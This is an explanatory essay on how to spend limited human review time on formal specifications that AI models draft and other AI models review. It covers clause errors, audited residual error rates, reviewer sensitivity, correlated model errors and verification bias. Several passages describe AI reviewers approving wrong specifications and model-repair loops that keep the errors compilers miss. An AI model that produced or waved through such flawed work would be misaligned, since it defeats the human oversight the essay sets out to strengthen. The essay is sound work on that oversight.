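# Allocating human spot checks over AI-written and AI-reviewed specifications

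## What is being checked, and why not everything?

A formal specification is a mathematically precise description of what a program or system must do. Engineers test software against specifications and sometimes generate software from them. The most demanding use is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every valid input. The formal statement of a theorem plays the same role in mathematics, because it defines what a proof must establish.

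A program specification usually has two parts. The precondition says what the program may be given as input, and the postcondition says what it must then return. Both consist of clauses, the smallest pieces that somebody can judge right or wrong separately.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, use a small search task to illustrate this. Given a sorted list of whole numbers and a number k, the program must return the leftmost position of k, or −1 if k does not occur. One clause of the precondition, in words, is "the list is sorted". In logic, for a list a of length n with positions counted from zero, it becomes:

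∀ i, j: 0 ≤ i < j < n → a[i] ≤ a[j]

The clause means that for all positions i and j, if i comes before j, then the entry at i is no larger than the entry at j. If the final ≤ is replaced with <, the clause is still well formed and no compiler will report an error. But it now requires a strictly increasing list, which excludes valid inputs such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.

A specification error is a clause that is formally valid but does not express what its author intended. A verifier (software that checks code against a specification) cannot detect this error by checking the code, and neither can a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks mathematical proofs mechanically, because both work from the formal text. The intent is unwritten or, at best, described in English. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

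### How a wrong clause gets past the machine

Agarwal and colleagues give four faulty versions of the search specification. They look alike as slips, but they affect a later proof quite differently.

| Faulty clause | Case that exposes it | Effect on a later proof |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition demands a strictly increasing list | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is valid, but the clause excludes it | Can succeed, but covers too few inputs |
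| Precondition checks only the list's length | 3, 2, 3 is unsorted, but the clause admits it | Fails for a correct binary search, which relies on sorting |
| Postcondition leaves out the answer −1 | k = 24 is absent from the list, and the clause rejects the correct answer | Fails for every program |
| Postcondition accepts any position holding k | Position 3 passes, though the leftmost 20 is at position 1 | Can succeed for a wrong program |

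In general, an extra hypothesis or a narrower conclusion makes a formal statement weaker than the intended one, while a dropped assumption makes it stronger (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026, *ProofVMM*). Their example is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for non-negative a and b. If a model writes a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 instead, Lean will accept a complete proof, but the theorem won't cover smaller values such as a = 1/2.

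A dropped hypothesis tends to be easier to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, contains a short piece of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The statement still compiles, but no proof of it will, so the mistake comes to light only if somebody tries to prove it and then suspects the statement rather than the prover.

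Sometimes the proof still goes through. Lean's square root returns 0 for negative numbers, so a model could replace the two separate conditions in the inequality above with a + b ≥ 0 and the claim would still be provable, though it would now include cases that have no mathematical meaning. Such default values can also mislead readers. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal claim that any non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The drafting model had left out the requirement that the matrices be invertible, and Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. One AI judge and one of three human reviewers gave this statement a 10.

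Missing input limits are even harder to notice. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had experts review specifications that its automatic checks had accepted, and every error the experts found was an input constraint that the model had left out. Typical omissions were a guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer or a range of permitted values. Random tests had missed these errors because random inputs rarely reach the boundary where the constraint matters.

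Other conditions are too weak. Lahiri discusses an AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs, and it forbade duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it, even when the inputs share elements. Changing a single symbol, from "if" to "if and only if", fixed it. The weakest postcondition is "ensures true", which any program satisfies. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) use it in *Spec-Harness* to show how little a verifier's approval can guarantee.

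Proving more things does not reliably help. Wang and colleagues write each postcondition twice, once as a logical description and once in a form that a computer can run on test cases, and then prove that the two agree. In nine problems the proof succeeded although the specification was wrong, because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. But in one clause, the proof attempt exposed an error that the human reviewer had missed. The clause used the pattern "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B", which Lean grouped as "(i < n → A) ↔ B". For positions past the end of the list, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so the clause required B there as well and rejected every output.

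Automatic repair makes matters worse, because a model that rewrites a statement until it compiles removes the errors the compiler can detect but keeps or adds errors that the compiler misses. Zhang and colleagues found that compiler feedback greatly increased the number of statements that compiled, but nearly half of the additional statements failed their check for faithfulness.

### From intent to use

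The process that concerns people with a limited amount of reading time runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody states the intent in ordinary language, as a problem description, a requirements document or a theorem in a paper.
2. A drafting model translates it into clauses. Software checks that these type-check, meaning that the symbols fit together grammatically, and may run them on test cases. The model repairs what fails.
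3. An AI reviewer, usually another model, compares the clauses with the stated intent. It accepts a clause or flags it as doubtful.
4. People spot-check some of the clauses. A spot check is a human reading of one clause against the stated intent, and it ends in a verdict.
5. The specification goes into use. Engineers prove code against it, derive tests from it or train further models on it, and whatever errors remain go along.

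In AuXSpec, a real pipeline of this kind, Kimi-K3 wrote Lean specifications for 3,037 programming problems, with up to 18 rounds of repair for each component, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged them. One author then read all 300 problems that the team had set aside as a benchmark. No person has reviewed the other 2,737, and Wang and colleagues note in their limitations that they would need a reviewed sample to estimate the error rate there.

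Models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two AI judges is not independent evidence, as Zhang and colleagues point out about their own pair. Replacing the human reader with a third model would cost less but provide a less independent check. People also misjudge clauses, but they are a different kind of reader, and some of them know what the intent was.

A specification for an open-ended AI system, such as a general-purpose assistant, starts from vaguer intent. *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues' report on a 2025 research seminar, lists uncertain task definitions and the question of what counts as a bug. The specification's clauses are also harder to test, because such a system can end up in far more situations than anyone can explore systematically.

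### The amount of reading

Mickus and Petkevičius note that once Lean has accepted a complete proof, a strange intermediate lemma cannot make a faithful theorem false, so a human reader needs to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of code, but the theorem itself takes only two lines to state.

Most statements are less compact. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A successful Lean check shows that the proof in a file establishes the statement in that file. Somebody still has to check whether that statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena counts around 38 cases, out of 290 theorems with Lean code, in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims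 a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4.

The comparison is usually easy for a mathematician fluent in Lean, but such people are scarce, and some statements depend on a great many definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has a formally verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in that classification.

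The post adds that the best evidence that this statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument is reasonable for errors that make a statement too strong. If the definition of one group were garbled, the classification would probably become false, and then no proof would exist. But the argument works badly for errors that make a statement too weak, because weak statements are easier to prove.

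Even short items can accumulate faster than a person can read them. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned 479 pages of textbook and research mathematics into 4,116 Lean declarations in about three weeks. At only five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

### A running example

Suppose a team has a specification of 1,000 clauses and time for 200 spot checks. The AI reviewer has flagged 100 clauses and accepted 900. These figures are invented to illustrate the effects of different choices about what to check.

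| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI reviewer | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Accepted by the AI reviewer | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The team sees only the last column, so it knows that 900 clauses were accepted but not that 27 of them are wrong.

Sensitivity is the share of wrong clauses that a checker recognises as wrong. The AI reviewer flagged 40 of the 67 wrong clauses, so its sensitivity is about 60%. Human readers' sensitivity is also below 100%, but we treat it as 100% here to keep the arithmetic simple.

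The residual error rate is the share of accepted clauses that are wrong, which here is 27 out of 900, or 3%. This sounds good while the reviewer's 60% sensitivity sounds poor, although both figures describe the same performance. The residual rate looks better largely because most of the clauses were right before review.

The inclusion probability is the known chance that a given clause is sampled. If the team reads every flagged clause, each of those has an inclusion probability of 1. If it then draws its remaining 100 checks at random from the 900 accepted clauses, each of those has an inclusion probability of one in nine, so every wrong clause found in that sample represents about nine among the 900. A team that picks clauses by feel doesn't know these probabilities, so it cannot use the errors it finds to estimate the total.

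### What the checks are for

Checking a spec involves at least three jobs, though teams tend to talk about it as one. Each job calls for a different sample.

A team that wants to find errors to fix should check the clauses it expects to be wrong. In the example, reading all 100 flagged clauses and 100 random accepted ones finds about 43 wrong clauses, while spreading the 200 checks evenly over the whole specification finds about 13. Checks meant only to find errors don't need to be random, and a good hunch about input limits may find more errors than any formula.

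Checking flagged clauses is nearly useless for estimating how many errors remain. Finding 40 wrong clauses among the 100 flagged gives the team no direct information about the other 900. For that, the team needs to check a random sample of the accepted clauses, and a larger sample gives a steadier estimate. If all 200 checks went to accepted clauses, they would find only about six errors, but they would provide a better basis for the 3% figure.

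Deciding whether to accept the specification, unlike the other two jobs, requires the team to set a limit on tolerable error before anyone starts reading. The team then needs enough checks to tell whether the error rate is above or below that limit, and may not need a precise estimate. A single wrong clause in a critical place can be enough to reject the specification, but finding no errors is much weaker evidence for accepting it. If 27 of the 900 accepted clauses are wrong, a team that reads 30 of them at random will find no errors about 40% of the time.

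## How often is a clause wrong after an AI reviewer has approved it?

The running example uses an invented figure of 3% for the share of accepted clauses that are wrong. To measure a real rate, people have to read specifications that AI judges have already accepted, and few teams have done this. In the audits below, between 4% and 10% of the accepted items were wrong. The items were whole specifications or theorem statements, so the rate per clause is probably lower.

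### Audits of accepted specifications

For AuXSpec, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 specifications that had compiled, passed their test cases and satisfied the AI judges. Two fairly small models that the team had trained for this task wrote 50 each. Two of the authors then read 60 each, with 20 in common, without knowing which model had written each specification. They found 10 of the 100 wrong, which is compatible with a true rate from 5.5% to 17.4%. (This is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, as are the other ranges here unless otherwise stated.) The two readers agreed on all 20 shared specifications, and they backed each error with a concrete input that the specification wrongly admits.

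All ten errors were missing input limits in the precondition. The readers found no errors in the 100 postconditions, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.7%. The judge's instructions explain much of this difference. The judge was told that a clause restricting the input belongs to the precondition, and was then asked only about conditions on the answer. No judge compared the precondition with the constraints in the problem text, and only a handful of test inputs exercised the precondition. The 10% is therefore an error rate for preconditions, which the AI reviewer did not review.

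Training may have increased the contrast, because the team had rewarded both models for passing these same tests and judges. Such training can correct only the errors that those checks detect.

The same team's review of its 300 benchmark problems produced a different result. One author compared every file with the problem description, without help from a model. That review and one later proof found errors in 22 problems, or 7.3% (4.9% to 10.9%). This rate overstates how often specifications were wrong, because 10 of the 23 faulty components were implementations (programs). The other 13 were preconditions and postconditions, spread over 12 or 13 problems, or about 4%. The true rate may be slightly higher, since proof attempts exposed mistakes that the reviewer had missed.

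Here the postconditions had more errors than the preconditions, ten against three. A larger model, Kimi-K3, wrote these specifications after a separate planning step had copied out the stated input constraints, with a rule against dropping or inventing any. That step may be why so few constraints were missing.

For mathematical statements, the best figures come from Zhang and colleagues. Their procedure accepts a Lean statement if it compiles and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, both give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An expert read a random sample of 70 accepted statements written by a GPT-5.2 agent with access to Lean and confirmed 67, an error rate of 4.3% (1.5% to 11.9%). In a second audit, three people scored the output of another system, Aristotle, without seeing the judges' grades. Their majority confirmed 44 of 46 accepted statements, also an error rate of 4.3%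 (1.2% to 14.5%). One of the two errors is debatable because the statement relied on Lean's type system for a property instead of stating it, and the readers split two to one over whether that was acceptable.

People also read the 67 compiling statements from the agent that the judges had rejected, and found 13 of them faithful. On the Aristotle sample, the team also tried LeanScorer, an older scoring method. People confirmed 36 of the 39 statements it accepted, nearly as good as the judges' record, but only 9 of the 20 it rejected. So two AI reviewers can have similar records on what they approve and still differ greatly in how much good work they reject.

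### From specifications to clauses

Suppose a specification has ten clauses and each is wrong with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰. For this to equal 10%, r must be about 1%. The conversion is rough because errors are unlikely to be fully independent in practice, but it shows that AuXSpec's 10% doesn't mean one clause in ten is wrong.

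Omissions are harder to count, because a constraint that the model left out isn't in the list of clauses to check. AuXSpec's readers handled this by judging whether the whole precondition admitted exactly the right inputs. A team that counts clauses needs to check a similar item, such as "the list of input limits is complete", or its residual error rate won't include omissions.

### Harder tasks and unreviewed drafts

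Two other studies report far higher error rates, but neither measures what remains after an AI reviewer's approval.

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects. For each one, the model received the code and had to write a formal specification of the required behaviour. Three AI auditors then tried to find faults in each specification, which passed only if a majority accepted it on all five criteria. On average, 56% passed. The pass rate was 61.4% for specifications in Lean and 46.0% for those in Nagini, a verifier for Python.

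The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification left out functions whose behaviour the issue concerned. Ma and colleagues call this a failure of faithfulness, using the term more narrowly than usual. Fewer than 4% of specifications wrongly excluded valid inputs, and fewer than 4% accepted a buggy version of a function they covered. The clauses that the model wrote were mostly sound, so a random spot check of them would find little wrong even if the specification left out half the task.

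*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the second study and comes from a different group. It tested three models on writing specifications in ACSL, a notation for C programs. Each model saw a written requirement and a program, but wasn't told that the program was wrong. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received a specification that parsed and matched the requirement, and the share was almost the same for all three models. Some of the failures were syntax errors, as between 19% and 46% of the specifications did not parse.

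Across the three models, 185 of the remaining specifications let a faulty program pass verification. According to the team's automatic classification, 74 of these were too weak to expose the bug, and 111 specified the program's wrong behaviour as correct. Adding an AI judge to compare the draft with the requirement and decide when to stop revising raised the overall success rate only from 25% to 29%. With GPT-5.5, the share of correct specifications peaked after the first revision and then fell.

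| What was judged | AI approval first? | Who judged | Judged wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuXSpec, specifications from two small models | Yes | Two authors | 10 of 100 | 5.5–17.4% |
| AuXSpec benchmark, specification parts only | Yes | One author | 12 or 13 of 300 | about 2–7% |
| Lean statements from a GPT-5.2 agent | Yes | One expert | 3 of 70 | 1.5–11.9% |
| Lean statements from Aristotle | Yes | Majority of three people | 2 of 46 | 1.2–14.5% |
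| SWE-Proof, specifications in Lean | No | Three AI auditors | 193 of 500 | 34.4–42.9% |
| ACSL specifications for faulty programs | No | People | 102 of 150, and 7 unclear | 60.2–74.9% |

The last row comes from a sample the researchers used to calibrate their automatic classifier, so it may not match the full set exactly.

Approval is only one reason for the gap between the upper and lower rows. The drafting models also had very different source material. A contest problem or a textbook theorem states nearly everything that the specification must contain, while a bug report may mention a symptom without saying which functions are involved. In the ACSL study, the material was misleading. The judges also differed. AuXSpec's readers were assessing their own system, and SWE-Proof's auditors are language models, which make errors too.

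None of these audits covers a safety specification for an open-ended AI system. The intent behind such a specification is at least as vague as a bug report, which is a good reason not to assume that the 4% found for textbook theorems applies to it.

### What an approval is worth

Three quantities determine how often an accepted clause is wrong. Let e be the share of clauses that are wrong when the drafting model finishes, s the AI reviewer's sensitivity, and f the share of right clauses that it flags by mistake. Of all the clauses, a share e(1 − s) is wrong but accepted, and a share (1 − e)(1 − f) is right and accepted. The residual error rate is the first share divided by the sum of both:

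P(wrong | accepted) = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

This is Bayes' theorem. Zhang and colleagues apply it to rejections instead of approvals, to work out what share of rejections are real errors. In the running example, e is 6.7%, s is about 60% and f is 60 out of 933, or 6.4%. The formula gives 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.873), or 3%, as before.

The reviewer's effect is easier to see in odds. The odds that a clause is wrong are e to (1 − e) before review, and approval multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f). In the running example that factor is 0.43, so approval cuts the odds of error by a little more than half. The factor is the same for any drafting error rate, as long as s and f don't change. With this reviewer, 0.4% of approved clauses would be wrong if the drafting model gets 1% of clauses wrong, and about 16% if it gets 30% wrong. If the reviewer checked whole specifications that fail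 as often as SWE-Proof's did on average, about a quarter of those it approved would be wrong.

We can run the same calculation backwards on real data. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-5.2 agent produced 198 compiling statements, and the judges accepted 131 and rejected 67. People confirmed that 54 of the rejected statements were wrong. If 3 in 70 accepted statements are also wrong, the judges let about 6 wrong ones through. That puts e at about 30%, the false-flag rate f at about 9%, and the judges' sensitivity at about 90%, though the small sample is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 78% to 97%. Approval therefore cut the odds of error roughly tenfold. The reviewer in the running example is much weaker, but its drafter is far better, so the residual error rate is slightly lower.

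To predict the residual rate for a new drafter, a team therefore needs to know the reviewer's sensitivity to that drafter's errors.

### How much do AI reviewers miss?

Two 2026 benchmarks have almost opposite results. They cover programs and hardware designs rather than formal clauses, but the reviewer's task is similar because it also involves comparing something with a description of what it should do.

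*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of hardware modules, each pair consisting of a correct and a buggy version. Twelve models judged the modules one at a time against the written specification, without running them. Eleven of the twelve missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. The models differed mainly in how often they rejected correct designs, with rates from 2% to 59%. In total, the twelve models made 325 false rejections and missed a bug 59 times.

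Some of those low miss rates come with many false rejections. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. A reviewer like that would flag more than 600 of the 1,000 clauses in the running example, and the team has time to read 200. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept both rates low, missing 3.5% of the bugs and rejecting 1.8% of the correct modules, so the trade-off is avoidable.

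Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, got much worse results from newer models. They took 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could run code, reviewed all 90 changes at three levels of effort. The best setting, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%, interval 33% to 58%), and the worst accepted 78%. False alarms were rare by comparison. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct changes at every level of effort.

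The labels in this second study are disputable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, and it clearly does for only 6. Some of the reviewer's apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable acceptances. Two of the authors have a commercial interest because they work for a company that makes an AI review tool, but the finding that the reviewer accepted nearly half the wrong changes does not favour such tools.

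Even so, the two results are probably compatible. Every buggy module in Mahmud's benchmark fails an ordinary test, whereas every wrong change in the study by Shen and colleagues had already passed such tests, so the easy errors were gone before review. Most of Mahmud's buggy modules also came from an older and weaker code generator. The origin of an error mattered within Mahmud's benchmark too. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

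A clause that has compiled, run on test cases and gone through several rounds of repair looks more like a change that has passed its tests. For the drafter in the running example, Haiku's hardware figures would give a residual rate of about 0.3%, while Opus's figures on the Django changes would give 3.3%, more than ten times as high. A team that takes a sensitivity from a published benchmark cannot easily tell which of these rates it is getting.

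### When the reviewer is weakest on the drafter's own errors

A single sensitivity figure averages over different kinds of error. Suppose that 30 of the 67 wrong clauses in the running example are input constraints that are too loose, and that the AI reviewer flags only 5 of these but 35 of the other 37. It still flags 40 wrong clauses and approves 27, as before, but 25 of those 27 are now loose input constraints.

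If the specification contains 200 input constraints and the reviewer flags 15 of them, then 25 of the 185 it accepts are wrong (13.5%), compared with 2 of the 715 other accepted clauses (0.3%). The overall rate of 3% therefore understates the error rate for input constraints and overstates it for other clauses.

If a better drafting model stops making the other 37 errors, the number of wrong clauses falls from 67 to 30, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only from 27 to 25. The reviewer's measured sensitivity drops from 60% to 17%, although the reviewer has not changed. Automatic repair in response to the reviewer's objections also lowers the measured sensitivity. The ten faulty specifications in AuXSpec's sample fit this pattern, since all their errors were in the one part that no judge examined.

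Zhang and colleagues also had their judge, GPT-5.2, grade statements by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that had compiled. Opus 5.5 and another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then examined these rejections and found real errors in only 4, though Opus was partly reviewing its own work. If their verdicts are right, nearly all of the judge's flags on improved drafters like these are false alarms. The team did not review the statements the judge accepted from either model, so these data don't show whether the error rate among accepted statements has also improved.

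### How far models err together

The drafter's typical errors are the ones that the reviewer is likeliest to miss if the two models have similar blind spots. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure this in the simplest setting, where two models independently judge the same false claims. Say the first model accepts a share p₁ of the false claims and the second a share p₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to fall for the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is then exactly

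p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of the false claims, both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, and 8.8% if their errors had a correlation of 0.3.

The team ran 15 openly available models on five datasets of ordinary-language statements. The average correlation ranged from about 0.25 to 0.4, depending on how the team read the models' verdicts. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. On a fourth, which contains simple factual statements, the figure stayed below 3%. The formula also applies to formal clauses, because it is only arithmetic, but these percentages don't, since the models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning and some were quite small. A drafting model that writes a wrong clause has in effect accepted it, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be even more correlated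 when one model checks another's work than when both judge somebody else's claims.

A common remedy is to use a reviewer from a different developer. In one of their comparisons, which read the models' internal activations instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the activations it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the correlation term in the formula accounts for only about half of the shared error, and the rest is the product of the two error rates. A more accurate reviewer reduces both parts, so it usually helps more than a reviewer from a different developer.

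Earlier studies also found that models' errors are correlated. Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would produce a match one time in three. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models, and Gorbett and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues (2025) for the same trend. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but other models will miss a larger share of those that remain.

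### What a second reviewer adds

Running the same reviewer again adds very little. Mahmud had three models judge each module five times, and all five votes were identical on 93% to 94% of the items. Taking the majority vote did not improve the results. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, and no verdict changed.

A second review found more errors when a different model did it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that had written the pieces reviewed them twice, each time in a fresh session, and found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22).

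The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from using a different model or a more capable one, because GPT-5.4 was both. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better on its own than the original model did.

It also has weaknesses that Song acknowledges. A program matched findings to planted errors, nobody checked its accuracy by hand, and no raw output survives from the same-model reviews. The headline pairing was among the best of several, and over all the runs the mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors. The two models' findings also overlapped more than independent findings would. In the runs that made up the mixed pair, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors and the original model found 56. Independent reviewers with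 those scores would have found about 96 between them, but these two found 85 and both missed the other 65.

Models from different developers can miss the same bug. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs that break professional conventions and asked four models from three families to find them without a specification. One function broke a medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis. All four models missed this bug in all five of their runs. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed it and asserted each time that the swapped figures were the official rule. The tests were small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to illustrate the problem, so the results can't be used to estimate how common it is. A second model would have helped with the fuel reserves,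 but a team would have needed someone who knew the coding guidelines to catch the diagnosis error.

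## What is lost by checking only where the AI models disagree?

In Zietsman's fuel-reserve test, Gemini caught the error and Claude didn't, so a person who checked only the cases where the models disagreed would have found it. That person would not have seen the diagnosis error, because all four models missed it.

In disagreement-triggered sampling, a team sends people the clauses on which models differ or which the AI reviewer flags, instead of choosing clauses at random. This finds many errors per hour of reading, but it gives the team no information about the clauses that every model accepted, and it can make a mediocre AI reviewer look perfect.

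### What triggers a check

The simplest trigger is a flag from the AI reviewer, which amounts to a disagreement between the reviewer and the drafting model.

A team with several AI reviewers can also look for cases where they disagree. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of code for finite element analysis (a method of engineering simulation), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case separately. If they differ on any label, the case goes to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra. A person could review those cases instead.

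Split votes alone are too narrow a trigger for human checks. Ma and colleagues describe a specification that represented a function's output only as a number code and merged two different kinds of error into one. All three auditors accepted it on four criteria and rejected it on faithfulness, so checking only split votes would have missed it.

A mismatch between two versions of the same clause, such as AuXSpec's paired postconditions, can also trigger a spot check without a reviewer. If the two versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong. After 3,037 problems had passed the tests and the AI judges, Wang and colleagues tried to prove each pair equivalent and found errors in 31 problems. Nineteen of the errors were in the logical version of the postcondition, which is never executed by the test cases.

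### Query by committee

Checking where models disagree is an idea from machine learning, where it reduces the number of examples people have to label. In query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, a program trains several classifiers on examples people have already labelled. Each classifier predicts a label for every unlabelled example, and a person labels the ones on which the predictions differ most. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes a version of this procedure.

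For a yes-or-no question, a committee of models disagrees most when half predict yes and half predict no. The answer then shows which half is wrong, whereas an answer that every model predicted changes little. In information theory, the information gained from an answer equals the uncertainty before it, and *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) explains that the committee's disagreement is an estimate of that uncertainty.

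A later family of methods makes the logic exact. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines the region of disagreement for a set H of candidate classifiers as every item x on which at least two of them differ:

DIS(H) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁, h₂ in H}

The basic method assumes that one of the remaining candidates is right about every item. If so, when all the candidates agree on an item, they are all right about it and nobody needs to check it.

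AI reviewers come with no such guarantee. In the running example, the reviewer accepted 27 wrong clauses from the drafting model, so both models are wrong about them. Researchers have extended the theory to cases where no candidate is perfect, but a team that reads only the flags is relying on the original assumption.

### Errors found per check

The method works well for finding errors. In the running example, 100 checks of flagged clauses find 40 errors, while 100 checks of randomly chosen clauses find about 7.

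The advantage over random checking depends on two numbers, the reviewer's sensitivity and the share of clauses it flags:

errors per flagged check ÷ errors per random check = sensitivity ÷ share flagged

Here that is 60% divided by 10%, or about 6. A reviewer that flags nearly everything loses most of this advantage. At the rates Mahmud measured for GPT-4.1 on hardware designs, a reviewer would flag 98% of the wrong clauses but about 62% of all clauses, so reading the flagged clauses would be only 1.6 times as productive as reading at random.

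Agarwal and colleagues have real data of this kind, with labels from test cases instead of human readers. GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 specifications it had written.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 142 | 26 | 168 |
| Accepted | 49 | 310 | 359 |
| Total | 191 | 336 | 527 |

About 85% of the flagged specifications were wrong, compared with 36% of all specifications, so checking the flagged ones found 2.3 times as many errors per check as random checking would have. This advantage is smaller than in the running example, mainly because errors were so common that random checks would also have found many.

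### Verification bias

If the team in the running example reads only the 100 flagged clauses, it finds 40 wrong ones. The reviewer's sensitivity then appears to be 40 out of 40, but it is actually 40 out of 67 because the reviewer missed 27 wrong clauses, which the team never read.

Every clause in the sample had a flag, so this result was certain before anyone read them. A reviewer that had missed a thousand errors would also have scored 100%. On Agarwal and colleagues' data, the same procedure would give a score of 142 out of 142 to a judge that missed at least a quarter of the wrong specifications.

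The reviewer looks worse than it is in another way. It accepted 873 of the 933 correct clauses, or 94%, but the team reads only the 60 it flagged, so the reviewer appears to reject every correct clause.

Both distortions are forms of verification bias, which arises when a checker's verdict determines which items get a trustworthy second look. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the same pattern in medicine. If only patients with a positive scan get the definitive test, the scan's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) looks too low.

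They also describe a variant in which positive and negative results both get a second test, but the positives get a better one. This makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. A team checking a specification could easily do this by having people read the flagged clauses and a second AI model reread the accepted ones. If the second model found 5 of the 27 remaining errors, the team would count 45 wrong clauses in total and calculate the first reviewer's sensitivity as 89%.

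### Discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories have argued since the 1990s about a closely related practice called discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. To evaluate a new test, a laboratory runs it alongside an existing test that is also imperfect. It then retests only the specimens on which the two disagree, using a third test, and corrects its results accordingly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against rechecking only the cases where diagnostic tests disagree. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates the problem using an example of 220 people whose true condition is known.

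| New test | Existing test | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree about nine people, and a perfect referee finds the new test is right about eight of them. A laboratory using discrepant analysis corrects the existing test's result for those eight and assumes the other 211 results are right because the tests agree. In the corrected figures, the new test detects 45 of 46 cases, or 98%. Its true sensitivity is 44 of 51, or 86%.

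Retesting only the disagreements can raise agreement but cannot lower it. In the example, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and the FDA points out that even a coin flip would raise it. Flipping a coin for each of the nine disagreements would bring agreement to about 98% on average. The agency calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison test. In *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, Lipman and Astles (1998) calculated the size of the distortion and found that it usually makes the new test look better than it is.

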